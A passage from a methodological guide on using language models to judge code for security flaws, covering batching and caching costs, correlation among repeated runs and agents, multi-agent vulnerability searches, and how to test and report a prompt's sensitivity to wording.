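A variance of 4.2 does not prove that the verdicts are separable, because the number of flags stays the same if a new batch changes one function's verdict from "safe" to "vulnerable" and another's the reverse way. The test also misses a shift that affects every batch equally. For example, Gemma-4 scored 49% of comments above the harm threshold when given them one at a time and 31% when given them in batches.

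To find these changes, the team can resend the same functions in new random batches, send some of them alone, and compare the verdicts for each function. Answers can also become too similar when identical prompts go to separate runs, which the next section covers.

### When to use one prompt per function

A function should have its own prompt when its verdict has consequences, such as approving a release or closing a warning, and when the flaw is hard to judge. A model's confidence is a poor guide to which cases are hard. In Xie and Alanwar's experiment, even when a model was confident about an item presented alone, its verdict on that item changed between batches 6–21% of the time on the harm and grading tasks.

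Batching is easier to justify for a first pass over easy questions, such as whether a function calls `malloc`. Even then, the team should shuffle the functions and compare a sample of the batch verdicts with verdicts from prompts that contain only one function.

Giving each piece of code its own prompt adds less cost than it might seem, because many providers charge less for text they have recently processed. If every prompt begins with the same instructions, the provider can store its work on that opening (a cached prefix) and reuse it. Anthropic charges at most a tenth of the normal input price for the cached part, as does OpenAI for GPT-5.6 and later models.

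For 2,000 tokens of shared instructions, functions of 500 tokens and a cached price of one tenth, Xie and Alanwar's formulas give these costs:

| Method | Calculation | Cost per function, in full-price input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One function per prompt, no cache | 2,000 + 500 | 2,500 |
| One function per prompt, cached | 0.1 × 2,000 + 500 | 700 |
| Batch of 25, no cache | 2,000 / 25 + 500 | 580 |
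| Batch of 25, cached | 0.1 × 2,000 / 25 + 500 | 508 |

Uncached single prompts cost more than four times as much as uncached batches. Caching the single prompts reduces the difference to 21%, or 38% if the batches are cached too. Cached single prompts are cheaper than uncached batches of five, which use 900 tokens per function. These figures exclude the cost of output and the one-time cost of storing the prefix.

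To get the discount, the team has to put everything that stays the same, including the question and the required answer format, before the code. A small difference near the start, such as Ji's example of a timestamp at the top of the prompt, can undo the saving. Anthropic and OpenAI cache only prefixes above a minimum length, from 512 to 4,096 tokens depending on the model, so a one-line question gets no discount.

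For analyser warnings, the model's fee is small compared with the cost of a reviewer's time. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) reports average costs of $0.0011 to $0.12 per warning, depending on the method and model, while a manual check typically took 10 to 20 minutes. If batching saved a few cents per warning, one extra false alarm could cancel the savings on dozens of warnings.

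## Putting the same question to many runs or agents

A team can also send one prompt many times, or give it to many agents that work at once. All these runs share the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the prompt and the code, so the same line of search is the most probable in each. If that line starts at the unchecked `fread`, most runs will start there. If eight of ten runs report that `read_records` is vulnerable, they therefore shouldn't be counted as eight independent opinions. In Semgrep's test, Claude Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight runs on the whole file.

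Ten runs are like ten throws of one loaded die. Each throw is separate, but the die is loaded the same way every time.

### The chance that ten runs find a flaw

Suppose each run has a 20% chance of finding a flaw. The chance that ten independent runs all miss it is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so the chance that at least one finds it is about 89%. If the other nine runs only copy the first run's answer, the chance stays at 20%.

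Real runs usually fall somewhere between, because the 20% is an average over flaws that are not equally hard for the model. These three invented models all find 20% of flaws in a single run:

| The model's chance of finding each flaw | Found by one run | Found by at least one of ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| 20% for every flaw | 20% | 89% |
| 40% for half the flaws, zero for the rest | 20% | 50% |
| 100% for a fifth of the flaws, zero for the rest | 20% | 20% |

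A single run cannot show which of these models a team has. Ten runs can, provided that someone compares which flaws each run found.

### What ten correlated runs are worth

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, apply a formula from survey research, where people in one household tend to answer alike. If n runs have an average correlation of ρ, they carry as much information as this number of independent runs:

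n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Ten runs with a correlation (ρ) of 0.6 are equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.6), or about 1.6, independent runs. Adding more runs hardly helps, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1/ρ, which here is about 1.7.

"Information" in this formula means the precision of an average, such as a model's accuracy on a test set. The formula doesn't give the chance that at least one run finds a flaw, as Bay and Yearick point out. For example, a correlation of 0.6 and an average detection rate of 20% fit a model that can find only 29% of the flaws, each in about two runs out of three. Ten runs of that model find 29% of the flaws. The same two numbers also fit a model that always finds 13% of the flaws and has an 8% chance per run of finding each of the others. Ten runs of that model find 62%.

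Bay and Yearick also measured where the correlation comes from, using maths problems and older Llama models. Differences in difficulty between problems produced correlations of 0.40 to 0.61. When they held the problem fixed, the correlation between sessions was only 0.0007. Repeated runs on the same problem are therefore nearly independent, but a problem that is hard for one run is equally hard for the others.

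### Agreement on right and wrong answers

Ten runs may all flag the original `read_records` because the overflow is there. They may also all flag the repaired version because the model misreads the new check. The runs agree completely in both cases, so agreement alone cannot show whether the answer is right.

Some published correlations mix the two. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) had five models classify software packages and found a correlation of about 0.52 between their answers. By the formula above, the five are equivalent to about 1.6 independent models. But this correlation is weak evidence of shared errors, because five perfect models would all give the right answers and so have a correlation of 1.

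A better measure is how often models agree when both are wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choices among the wrong options. The more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

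Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. The correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent models of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that 16 judges were worth about 4.7 independent ones on other tasks. Neither study asked the judges to find security flaws, but *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) reports a unanimous error in that work, in which more than 80 agents endorsed a vulnerability that did not exist.

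### Repeated scans of the same code

In *The History Is the Detector* (2026), Wu, Eykholt and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to scan one version of the Python image library Pillow ten times. In each scan, fixed rules selected the same 8,115 suspicious places, and the model then judged them. *Mjolnir* (2026) describes five scans of firmware and hardware designs for security chips. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), from the security company Snyk, had several models scan JavaScript code five times each and compared their reports with those of Snyk's scanner. The table counts distinct findings. For the JavaScript test, it counts only those that Snyk's scanner had not reported.

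| Code | Identical scans | Distinct findings | In every scan | In one scan only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pillow | 10 | 243 | 56 | 55 |
| Security chips | 5 | 25 | 3 | 16 |
| JavaScript, extra reports | 5 | 161 | 22 | 80 |

A typical Pillow scan contained only about 55% of the findings that the ten scans produced together. Three scans together produced 76% of them and five produced 86%. This variation doesn't show in the number of findings, which ranged from 125 to 147 per scan. The model also gave 93.1% of the 8,115 places the same verdict all ten times, mostly because it dismissed nearly all of them.

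The model judged the places in small batches. When one verdict changed between scans, others in the same batch tended to change too (a correlation of 0.71), but verdicts in different batches changed independently.

Recurrence across runs is an imperfect sign that a finding is real. In the JavaScript test, 85% of the models' findings that Snyk's scanner had also reported appeared in all five scans, compared with 14% of those it had not reported. This gap may only mean that a rule-based scanner and a language model both reliably find the most obvious flaws. The findings that Snyk's scanner did not report could be false alarms or real flaws that it missed.

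In Pillow, the places that reached the model included five flaws that the maintainers later disclosed. A typical scan reported one of them, and the ten scans together reported four. Ten independent runs with a 20% chance of finding each flaw would find 4.5 on average, so repetition worked almost as well as it could here, although five flaws are very few. If each scan reported one known flaw, there were ten reports across four flaws. At most one flaw can then have appeared in more than half of the scans, so a majority vote would have discarded at least three of the four.

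A team looking for flaws should therefore pool the findings from all runs and check each one. Voting only helps when the model's most common answer is right. Bay and Yearick examined a small model's answers to 500 maths problems, with 256 answers per problem. At least one answer was correct for 88% of the problems, but the most common answer was correct for only 45%. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) cites a similar result for programming, where voting among models filtered out correct solutions that only a minority had proposed. Pooling requires a way to recognize a correct finding, such as an input that makes the program crash.

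### Sameness in open-ended answers

Deciding where to look for flaws is more open-ended than finding them, which has right and wrong answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied how similar models' responses are when a request is open-ended, such as writing a metaphor about time. They collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 requests, and scored how close the responses were in meaning, where 1 means identical. When they compared a model's responses to the same request, the average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Responses from different models were nearly as similar, with averages of 0.71 to 0.82.

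These scores look extreme because they are compared with a weak baseline. Jiang and colleagues cite scores of 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired responses, which mostly answer different requests. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) compared responses that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. The original pairs exceeded 0.8 about two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. Nobody has collected a matching set of human answers, and people may also tend to describe time as a river.

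Similarity between bug reports also needs careful interpretation. If many runs examine the same few places and leave the rest of the code unread, that is a better sign of a problem than similar wording. Two correct reports on `read_records` will both mention `count * 16` and `malloc`.

### Anthropic's 45 agents

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reported an experiment in which 45 agents received an identical prompt to find vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all of them could post on a shared forum and review each other's findings. A separate agent decided which findings were new and valid. For comparison, Anthropic ran agents that worked alone, each on an assigned part of the code. These are the results with Claude Mythos Preview:

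| | Agents with a shared forum | Agents working alone |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Tokens per vulnerability | about 100,000 | about 310,000 |
| Where they searched | Anywhere in the projects | Assigned parts of the core directories |

The two methods found twelve vulnerabilities in common. Those twelve are more than half of what the separate agents found, though Anthropic calls the methods largely complementary.

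Differences other than the forum may help explain the twelvefold gap in totals. The group used four times as many tokens, and about half of its findings lay outside the core directories, where the separate agents weren't told to look. Without those findings, the group used about 200,000 tokens per vulnerability, a rate Anthropic considers comparable to that of the separate agents. The group also chose its own targets, built tools and specialized in particular kinds of flaw. Anthropic reports no third group with the same prompt and freedom but no forum, so the effect of communication remains unknown.

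Other experiments in the same post show how similarly agents can behave when nothing distinguishes them. Thirty agents started building a game at the same moment, and 18 gave their branch (a separate line of work in the shared code) the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a group to build something impressive, over half of the agents chose either a ray tracer (a program that draws realistic images) or a compiler that can compile itself. Although those agents could talk to each other, the ones with similar projects ran into similar failures.

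These are examples rather than measured rates. A shared branch name is harmless, but the same tendency could lead thirty reviewers to open the same file first and stop at the same plausible flaw.

### Assigning different files or flaw types

The most direct remedy is to give each run a different part of the code. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic did this in its earlier work with Mythos Preview. The prompt essentially asked each agent to find a security vulnerability in the program, but told each one to focus on a different file. The stated reason was to avoid finding the same bug hundreds of times.

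Claude first ranked the files from 1 to 5 by how likely they were to contain interesting bugs. A file that only defines constants would get a 1, and one that reads raw data from the internet would get a 5. The agents started with the highest-ranked files. A final agent then had to confirm that each reported bug was real and interesting.

About a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and found the 27-year-old flaw along with several dozen other problems. That shows the method can work, but Carlini and colleagues give no results for agents without assigned files. The method also depends on the ranking, because it may take a long time for an agent to be assigned a low-ranked file that contains a flaw.

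Cloudflare also divides the work by type of flaw. *Project Glasswing: what Mythos showed us* (Bourzikas, 2026) describes about fifty agents running at once, each with one class of attack and a hint about where to look. Agents mark areas they did not cover thoroughly, and the system assigns those areas again. This counteracts the model's tendency to drift towards kinds of attack that have already worked. Bourzikas reports better coverage than from a single agent with a broad request, but gives no figures.

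A list of flaw types can also leave gaps. Pillow's maintainers disclosed 21 flaws after the version that Wu and colleagues scanned, and 16 of them never reached the model. For eight of those, the system had no rule for the type of flaw, so repeated runs could not have found them. Some runs should therefore keep the general question, even when most look for a named flaw.

### Changing the model

Different models find different flaws. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, 24 combinations of model and software each scanned the same production codebase twice. Together they found 265 confirmed security flaws. The best combination found 60.4% of them over its two runs, and 14.3% were each found by only one model. Running the same combination a second time also helped, since an average run found only 68% to 91% of the flaws that the two runs found together.

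In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), adding a different model produced modestly more varied findings than running the same model again. Two reviews by the same model shared 52.2% of their findings, while reviews by different models shared 37% to 46%.

On Pillow, one GPT-5-mini scan contained 78% of the findings that the larger GPT-5.5 reported, about the same as the 79% overlap between two GPT-5-mini scans. A GPT-5.5 scan cost about $900 and a GPT-5-mini scan about $161, so five scans with the small model were cheaper than one with the large model. Nobody confirmed the findings by running the code, so the comparison covers only what the models reported.

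The task probably explains why a new model added so little. Every model in Wu and colleagues' system judged the same list of places, whereas in Echo's test the models chose where to look, and most issues came from only one model. Wu and colleagues' comparison on the encryption library wolfSSL also suggests the search method matters. Their system found 33 of 64 known flaws with GPT-5-mini, and adding a second model raised this to 35. Three other systems, which searched differently and used other models, found eight more.

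A majority vote across models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but an error shared by many models often won the vote.

A different model may be more useful for checking a finding or a repair. *Refute-or-Promote* describes a project in which reviewers from another model family found errors in 3 of 19 fixes that models from the original family had approved. A fresh reviewer from the original family might have caught some of these errors too, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of changing the family.

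### Raising the temperature or rewording the prompt

A higher temperature should make runs differ more, but it does not give the model new knowledge or a new part of the code to read. Jiang and colleagues raised the temperature from 1.0 to 2.0 and used min-p sampling, which drops very unlikely words to keep the text coherent, but 61.2% of response pairs still had a similarity score above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues object that min-p has no proven effect on diversity, so its failure to make responses differ more is poor evidence that other settings would fail.

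Kohli tried two temperatures and three versions of the prompt, but the nine judges still provided only as much information as two to two and a half independent votes. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which programs written by a language model were less varied than the code in its training data, whatever the temperature or prompt. None of these studies measured whether a higher temperature uncovers more security flaws.

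Rewording has somewhat better support, at least for writing tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues tested five prompts that asked for originality in different ways. The strongest ones reduced the most common idea's share of classifiable responses from 48% to about 35%, but did not significantly increase the number of different ideas. Rewording a question about code also risks changing only the model's threshold for answering "vulnerable". Asking one run to trace `count` and another to trace what `fread` returns is more likely to produce different searches than asking both to be creative.

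### Letting agents see earlier findings

An agent that knows what others have found can look elsewhere. Anthropic's forum made this possible, and Cloudflare includes earlier coverage of an area in each agent's instructions. The same information can also lead agents to the same answer, as earlier verdicts did in Xie and Alanwar's batches.

Anthropic tested a related problem by dividing facts among four agents that had to choose between two options. Facts known to all four favoured the wrong option, while facts known to only one agent favoured the right one. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, but groups of the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the groups had enough evidence between them to choose correctly.

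It is safer to share findings during the search and withhold other agents' verdicts during the check. For `read_records`, an agent still searching can learn that another agent has already reported the multiplication, and move on to `fread`. The agent that checks the multiplication should get the code and the specific claim, but not how many runs agreed. Similarly, Cloudflare's checking agent rereads the code with a different prompt, tries to disprove the finding and cannot add findings of its own.

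## Testing a prompt for sensitivity and reporting the result

A team that plans to rely on a prompt can measure how much the model's verdicts depend on the wording. The test needs about a hundred flawed functions, the repaired version of each, a few wordings of the question, and at least two runs of each wording.

### Deciding what counts as a serious change

The team should first write down how it will use the verdict. If functions judged "safe" skip review, a change from "vulnerable" to "safe" on flawed code is the harmful kind, and the team should set the largest loss of recall it would accept. If the verdict only decides which functions reviewers read first, the team can tolerate more changes.

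Researchers should decide how large an effect must be to matter before they see any results. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, tested whether models that grade text give the same verdict when the instruction is reworded, and treated effects below two percentage points as too small to matter. They disclose that they chose this threshold after seeing the first model's results, but a threshold chosen at that stage is easy to fit to the results.

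### Collecting the code

The test should pair each flawed function with its repaired version, preferably from a fix published after the model's training data ends. Otherwise the model may have memorized the fix. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) added 20% of the test data to a model's fine-tuning data, which raised its F1 score by 0.08 to 0.11. Memorization may also make a prompt look more stable than it is, because the model could give the same verdict however the question is worded. Camarato and colleagues used flaws disclosed between 1999 and 2024 and acknowledge that some may have been in their models' training data.

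A programmer should check that the flaw is present in the first version and gone from the second, and note any other flaws. Each question then needs its own list of correct answers.

### Writing paraphrases and separate questions

Paraphrases must have the same correct answer for every function. Questions that can have different answers belong in a separate set, even if they look alike. For `read_records`, the two sets might be:

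| Question | Set | Original function | Repaired function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this function contain an integer overflow? | Paraphrases | Yes | No |
| Is there an integer overflow in this function? | Paraphrases | Yes | No |
| Is an integer overflow present in this function? | Paraphrases | Yes | No |
| Is there a problem in this function? | Separate questions | Yes | Yes |
| Is this function free of integer overflows? | Separate questions | No | Yes |

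Bellibatlu and colleagues checked that the two wordings in each pair called for the same labels, gave "yes" the same meaning, used words for the same concept, and were not near-duplicates. They had withdrawn an earlier version of their benchmark partly because one wording reversed the meaning of "yes", which made consistent models look inconsistent. No independent reader confirmed that the 40 new pairs were equivalent. Two colleagues can check a handful of wordings for equivalence in a few minutes.

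Scoring how similar prompts are in meaning with software is no substitute for running them and comparing the answers. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), reworded prompts scored 0.92 to 0.95 for similarity, but the agreement between their verdicts ranged from 0 to 0.7 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Verdicts from more similar prompts did not agree more often.

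### Keeping everything else the same

The team should keep the exact model version, temperature, output limit and parser constant, and give each function its own prompt so other code cannot affect the verdict. If the team runs the model itself, Evertz and colleagues also recommend recording the quantization, which is how coarsely the software rounds the model's weights to save memory.

The words a model can choose as answers also need to stay the same throughout a test. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) had a model sort scientific questions into categories. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning lowered agreement with the original results to a kappa of about 0.7. Replacing the category names with neutral codes, while keeping every definition, lowered it to about 0.56. Changing "vulnerable" to "unsafe" halfway through a test could therefore change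 verdicts by itself.

### Running identical prompts twice

In the same study, two runs of an identical prompt disagreed on 3% to 7% of items even at a temperature of zero, so every wording needs at least one repeat. Camarato and colleagues ran each configuration once and left run-to-run variation for future work.

Repeating identical prompts can change the conclusion of a sensitivity test, because it shows how often the answers vary at random. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) varied the labelled examples in a prompt about whether a portrait was real. This changed 14.4% of GPT-5.4's verdicts and 6.8% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. Most of GPT-5.4's apparent sensitivity was random variation, since its verdicts changed only 1.2 to 1.3 times as often as they did between identical runs. Claude's changed at least 3.4 times as often.

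### Three measures

The flip rate is the share of functions whose verdict differs between two prompts. The spread is the difference in a score, such as recall, between the best and the worst prompt. The spread tends to grow as the team tries more prompts, so it is hard to interpret unless the report also gives the number of prompts tried.

The third measure is the excess flip rate, which is the flip rate between two prompts minus the average flip rate between identical runs of each. Suppose a model calls one function vulnerable in 90% of runs with prompt A and 60% with prompt B. Single runs of the two prompts will disagree 42% of the time (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6). Two runs of A will disagree 18% of the time and two runs of B 48%, for an average of 33%. The excess is 9 points, which is the square of the 30-point difference:

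excess flip rate = (0.9 − 0.6)² = 0.09

Repeating only prompt A would have given an excess of 24 points, so the team should repeat both prompts. Because the measure squares the difference, it makes moderate shifts look small. A model that switches from always answering "vulnerable" to always answering "safe" has an excess of 100 points, but one that goes from answering "vulnerable" 60% of the time to 40% has an excess of 4 points.

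A low excess can therefore come from a very erratic model. Bellibatlu and colleagues saw this when Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the coherence of summaries. When called directly, the model agreed with itself 99.8% of the time on identical prompts and 79.2% after rewording. When agent software sent it 50 items at a time, the figures were 68.4% and 56.0%. The gap shrank from about 21 points to 12, although the ratings were less stable on both measures. Bellibatlu and colleagues sensibly do not interpret results where a model agrees with itself less than 90% of the time.

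### An example with 200 functions

Suppose a team tests two paraphrases, A and B, on 100 flawed functions and their 100 repaired versions. These are two possible results:

| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "Vulnerable" with both prompts | 86 | 94 |
| "Vulnerable" with A, "safe" with B | 24 | 16 |
| "Safe" with A, "vulnerable" with B | 8 | 16 |
| "Safe" with both prompts | 82 | 74 |
| Total flagged with A | 110 | 110 |
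| Total flagged with B | 94 | 110 |
| Flip rate | 16% | 16% |
| Net change in functions flagged | −8 points | 0 |
| McNemar's exact test, p | 0.007 | 1 |

McNemar's test uses only the functions whose verdict changed. If neither prompt makes the model more likely to answer "vulnerable", each change is equally likely to go either way, like a fair coin toss. Case 1 has 32 changes. In 32 tosses, a split at least as uneven as 24 to 8 happens only about seven times in a thousand, so the team can reasonably conclude that B makes this model flag less code.

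In case 2, the changes split evenly, so the test finds no shift in either direction. Both prompts flag 110 functions, but 32 functions get a different verdict, so a report that gave only the totals would wrongly suggest that the wording made no difference. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar result for one of three models given the same tool-use tasks in four wordings. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy was 82% with all four, but the wording affected which tasks it got right far more than a rerun did.

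The repeats show whether the 32 changes in case 2 are more than random variation. Suppose 10 functions change between two runs of A and 14 between two runs of B. The average is 12, or 6%, so the excess flip rate is 10 points. To test whether this excess could be chance, the team can compare the first run of A with both the second run of A and the first run of B. If four functions changed in both comparisons, 28 changed only after rewording and 6 only on the rerun. The same coin-toss calculation gives p of about 0.0002, so the wording does affect individual verdicts.

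McNemar's test does not show which prompt is better. In case 1, if 13 of the 24 changes to "safe" and 4 of the 8 changes to "vulnerable" were on flawed functions, B would lower recall by 9 points and the false positive rate by 7, which is mostly a shift in the threshold. If instead 22 of the 24 changes to "safe" were on repaired functions and all 8 changes to "vulnerable" were on flawed ones, B would raise recall by 6 points and lower the false positive rate by 22.

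The p-value of 0.007 also assumes that the 200 functions are independent, but a flawed function and its repaired version are nearly the same text. In the extreme case, where every change affected both versions, only 12 pairs would have changed one way and 4 the other, and the p-value would be 0.077. A cautious team runs the test separately on the flawed and the repaired functions, or counts each pair once.

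Small samples make the test more likely to miss a real difference. With 40 functions and about the same proportions, five answers would change one way and two the other, for a p-value of 0.45. Making many comparisons raises the chance of a false positive. A common correction divides the usual limit of 0.05 by the number of comparisons. Five wordings give ten pairs, so the limit would be 0.005, and a p-value of 0.007 would no longer pass.

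### Comparing a cue or a different question

To test a cue, such as the author's rank, the team also needs to measure how often verdicts change after an edit unrelated to the cue, because adding any sentence may change some of them. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they instead paraphrased one sentence, the model changed 14.1%. The difference is too small to show that changing the gender had more effect than paraphrasing.

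In a second experiment, on medical triage, 14 of 24 effects exceeded random variation, but 12 of those 14 were not clearly larger than the effect of a paraphrase, so repeating identical prompts would not have been enough. The flip rate on one question rose from 6% to 14% as the share of reworded text rose from 5% to 60%, so the paraphrase should change about as much text as the cue does.

For a cue about who wrote `read_records`, a suitable control would add an irrelevant sentence of similar length, perhaps about the day the file was last opened. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* compared its cues with a neutral prompt that had no added sentence, so some of the measured effect may come from the extra text itself. Its comparisons between reassuring and alarming cues are less exposed to this problem because both add text.

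Two different questions need separate scoring, each against its own correct answers.

### Earlier measures of sensitivity

The spread, the difference in accuracy between the best and worst prompt formats, comes from Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. They changed only formatting, such as capital letters, spacing and the punctuation between "Passage" and the text after it. LLaMA-2-13B had a spread of 76 points on one task. That figure became famous, but the median spread was 7.5 points. They tried ten formats per task, so testing more could have revealed larger spreads.

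Formatting could also change which of two models scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points with one format, the other led by at least two points with a different format about 14% of the time. Both leads were statistically significant by McNemar's test in 76% of those reversals, so a low p-value with one prompt is weak evidence that the same model will lead with another.

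A spread in accuracy misses some changes. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, point out that it treats a model that repeats one wrong answer like a model that gives a new wrong answer each time. Their index instead measures how much a response's probability changes when another prompt with the same intent replaces the original:

ψ = 1 / [N(N − 1)] × Σᵢ Σⱼ (1 / Lⱼ) × |ln[P(yⱼ | xᵢ) / P(yⱼ | xⱼ)]|

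N is the number of prompts, xⱼ is one prompt, yⱼ is the model's response to it, and Lⱼ is the response's length in tokens. Suppose two prompts both produce the one-token answer "vulnerable", with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. The index is ln(0.9 / 0.6), or about 0.41, even though the verdict is the same. POSIX can therefore detect when a function's verdict is close to changing, but it requires token probabilities, which some commercial models do not provide. Its value is also harder to relate to a decision than a count of changed verdicts.

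### Does rigid scoring create the sensitivity?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported prompt sensitivity comes from the scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. One benchmark was a set of multiple-choice science questions, usually scored by comparing the probabilities that a model gives to the answer options, without using a full reply. Scored this way, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a second model read the replies and judged whether they were correct, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points.

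The paper also gives a range of 0.17, or 17 points, for the second method, which is impossible for 12 results with such a small standard deviation. The figure is probably a misprint for 0.017.

This is a strong objection to the older figures. Sclar and colleagues' main results also came from ranking the probabilities of answer options, and their alternative, an exact text match, was even stricter. A lenient reader is one remedy, but a program that recognizes equivalent answers can also work. Hua and colleagues found similarly low sensitivity when they used a well-designed program of this kind on mathematics problems. For code, fixed verdict words and a tested parser can do the same job.

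Hua and colleagues' own check by human readers also shows why stable accuracy is not enough. The readers marked answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. Correctness was the same under every template for 73% of the questions, which Hua and colleagues treat as evidence of stability. But for the other 27%, at least one template changed whether the answer was right.

Later work has tested how stable the judging models are. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that a second prompt changed the preferred answer in 5 of 20 comparisons, but the sample is tiny and the second prompt also added step-by-step instructions. *JudgeSense* is a much larger study that covered 25 models and 880 items, used strict parsing and repeated identical prompts. Beyond random variation, rewording lowered agreement by 5.7 points when models judged whether a statement was true, by 4.5 and 3.4 points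 when they chose between two texts, and by 18.1 points when they rated summaries from 1 to 5.

More than half of that last effect disappeared when Bellibatlu and colleagues reduced the five ratings to high and low. A two-way verdict on code most resembles the true-or-false task, so an excess of several points is a reasonable first guess, though none of the items was code. Rigid scoring therefore explains the most dramatic older results, but some sensitivity remains without it.

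*Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026) runs the programs that models write, which avoids both text matching and judge models. A tester can check an alleged flaw in the same way, by running the function with an input that should trigger it.

### Common faults

A team that chooses the best-scoring prompt and reports its score on the same functions exaggerates the prompt's quality, because part of its lead is luck. Liu and Gao's reworded prompt, for instance, gained much less on new functions. The team should choose the prompt using one set of pairs and report its score on another, keeping both versions of a function in the same set.

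Testing only flawed code leaves false alarms uncounted.

Counting abstentions as "safe" can create a false effect. Suppose that in case 1, 15 of the 24 changes from "vulnerable" to "safe" were replies with no readable verdict. That leaves 9 changes one way and 8 the other, and the apparent shift disappears. The problem would then be that B produces unreadable replies, which needs a different fix. Bellibatlu and colleagues also record refusals separately from unreadable replies, because a better parser can fix only the unreadable ones.

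Mistaking two different questions for paraphrases is harder to notice, because the model's answers change between them just as they would if the model were unstable. Comparing the correct answers in the table reveals the mistake before anyone runs the model.

These faults are common even in published research. Evertz and colleagues checked 72 papers on language models and security for nine pitfalls, including data leakage, prompt sensitivity and unclear model versions. Every paper had at least one, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls found.

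### What to report

A report on a prompt should state:

- the decision the verdict serves, and the size of change that the team had decided would matter
- the source and dates of the code, the number of flawed and repaired functions, and who checked the labels
- the full text of every prompt tried, including rejected ones
- the exact model version, the access date, the settings and any agent software around the model
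- the parser's rules, and the number of abstentions and refusals with the way they count in the scores
- recall and false positive rate for each prompt, with the spread and the number of prompts
- the flips in each direction, separately for flawed and repaired code, next to the flip rate between identical runs
- the statistical test, its p-value and the number of comparisons

The team should also keep the raw replies. If it later finds a fault in the parser, it can rescore the replies without paying for new runs, even if the provider has withdrawn the model.

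### Repeating the test after an update

A team should test its prompts again when the model version, temperature, parser or agent software changes, because the prompt that worked best before may not work best now. Evertz and colleagues warn that one model name can refer to different internal versions over time, so a team that cannot lock the version should rerun a small part of the test on a schedule.

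If the old version of the model is still available, the team can give both versions the same prompt and functions and apply McNemar's test to the changed verdicts. It should also add functions from recent fixes, since the new version's training data may include the older functions.
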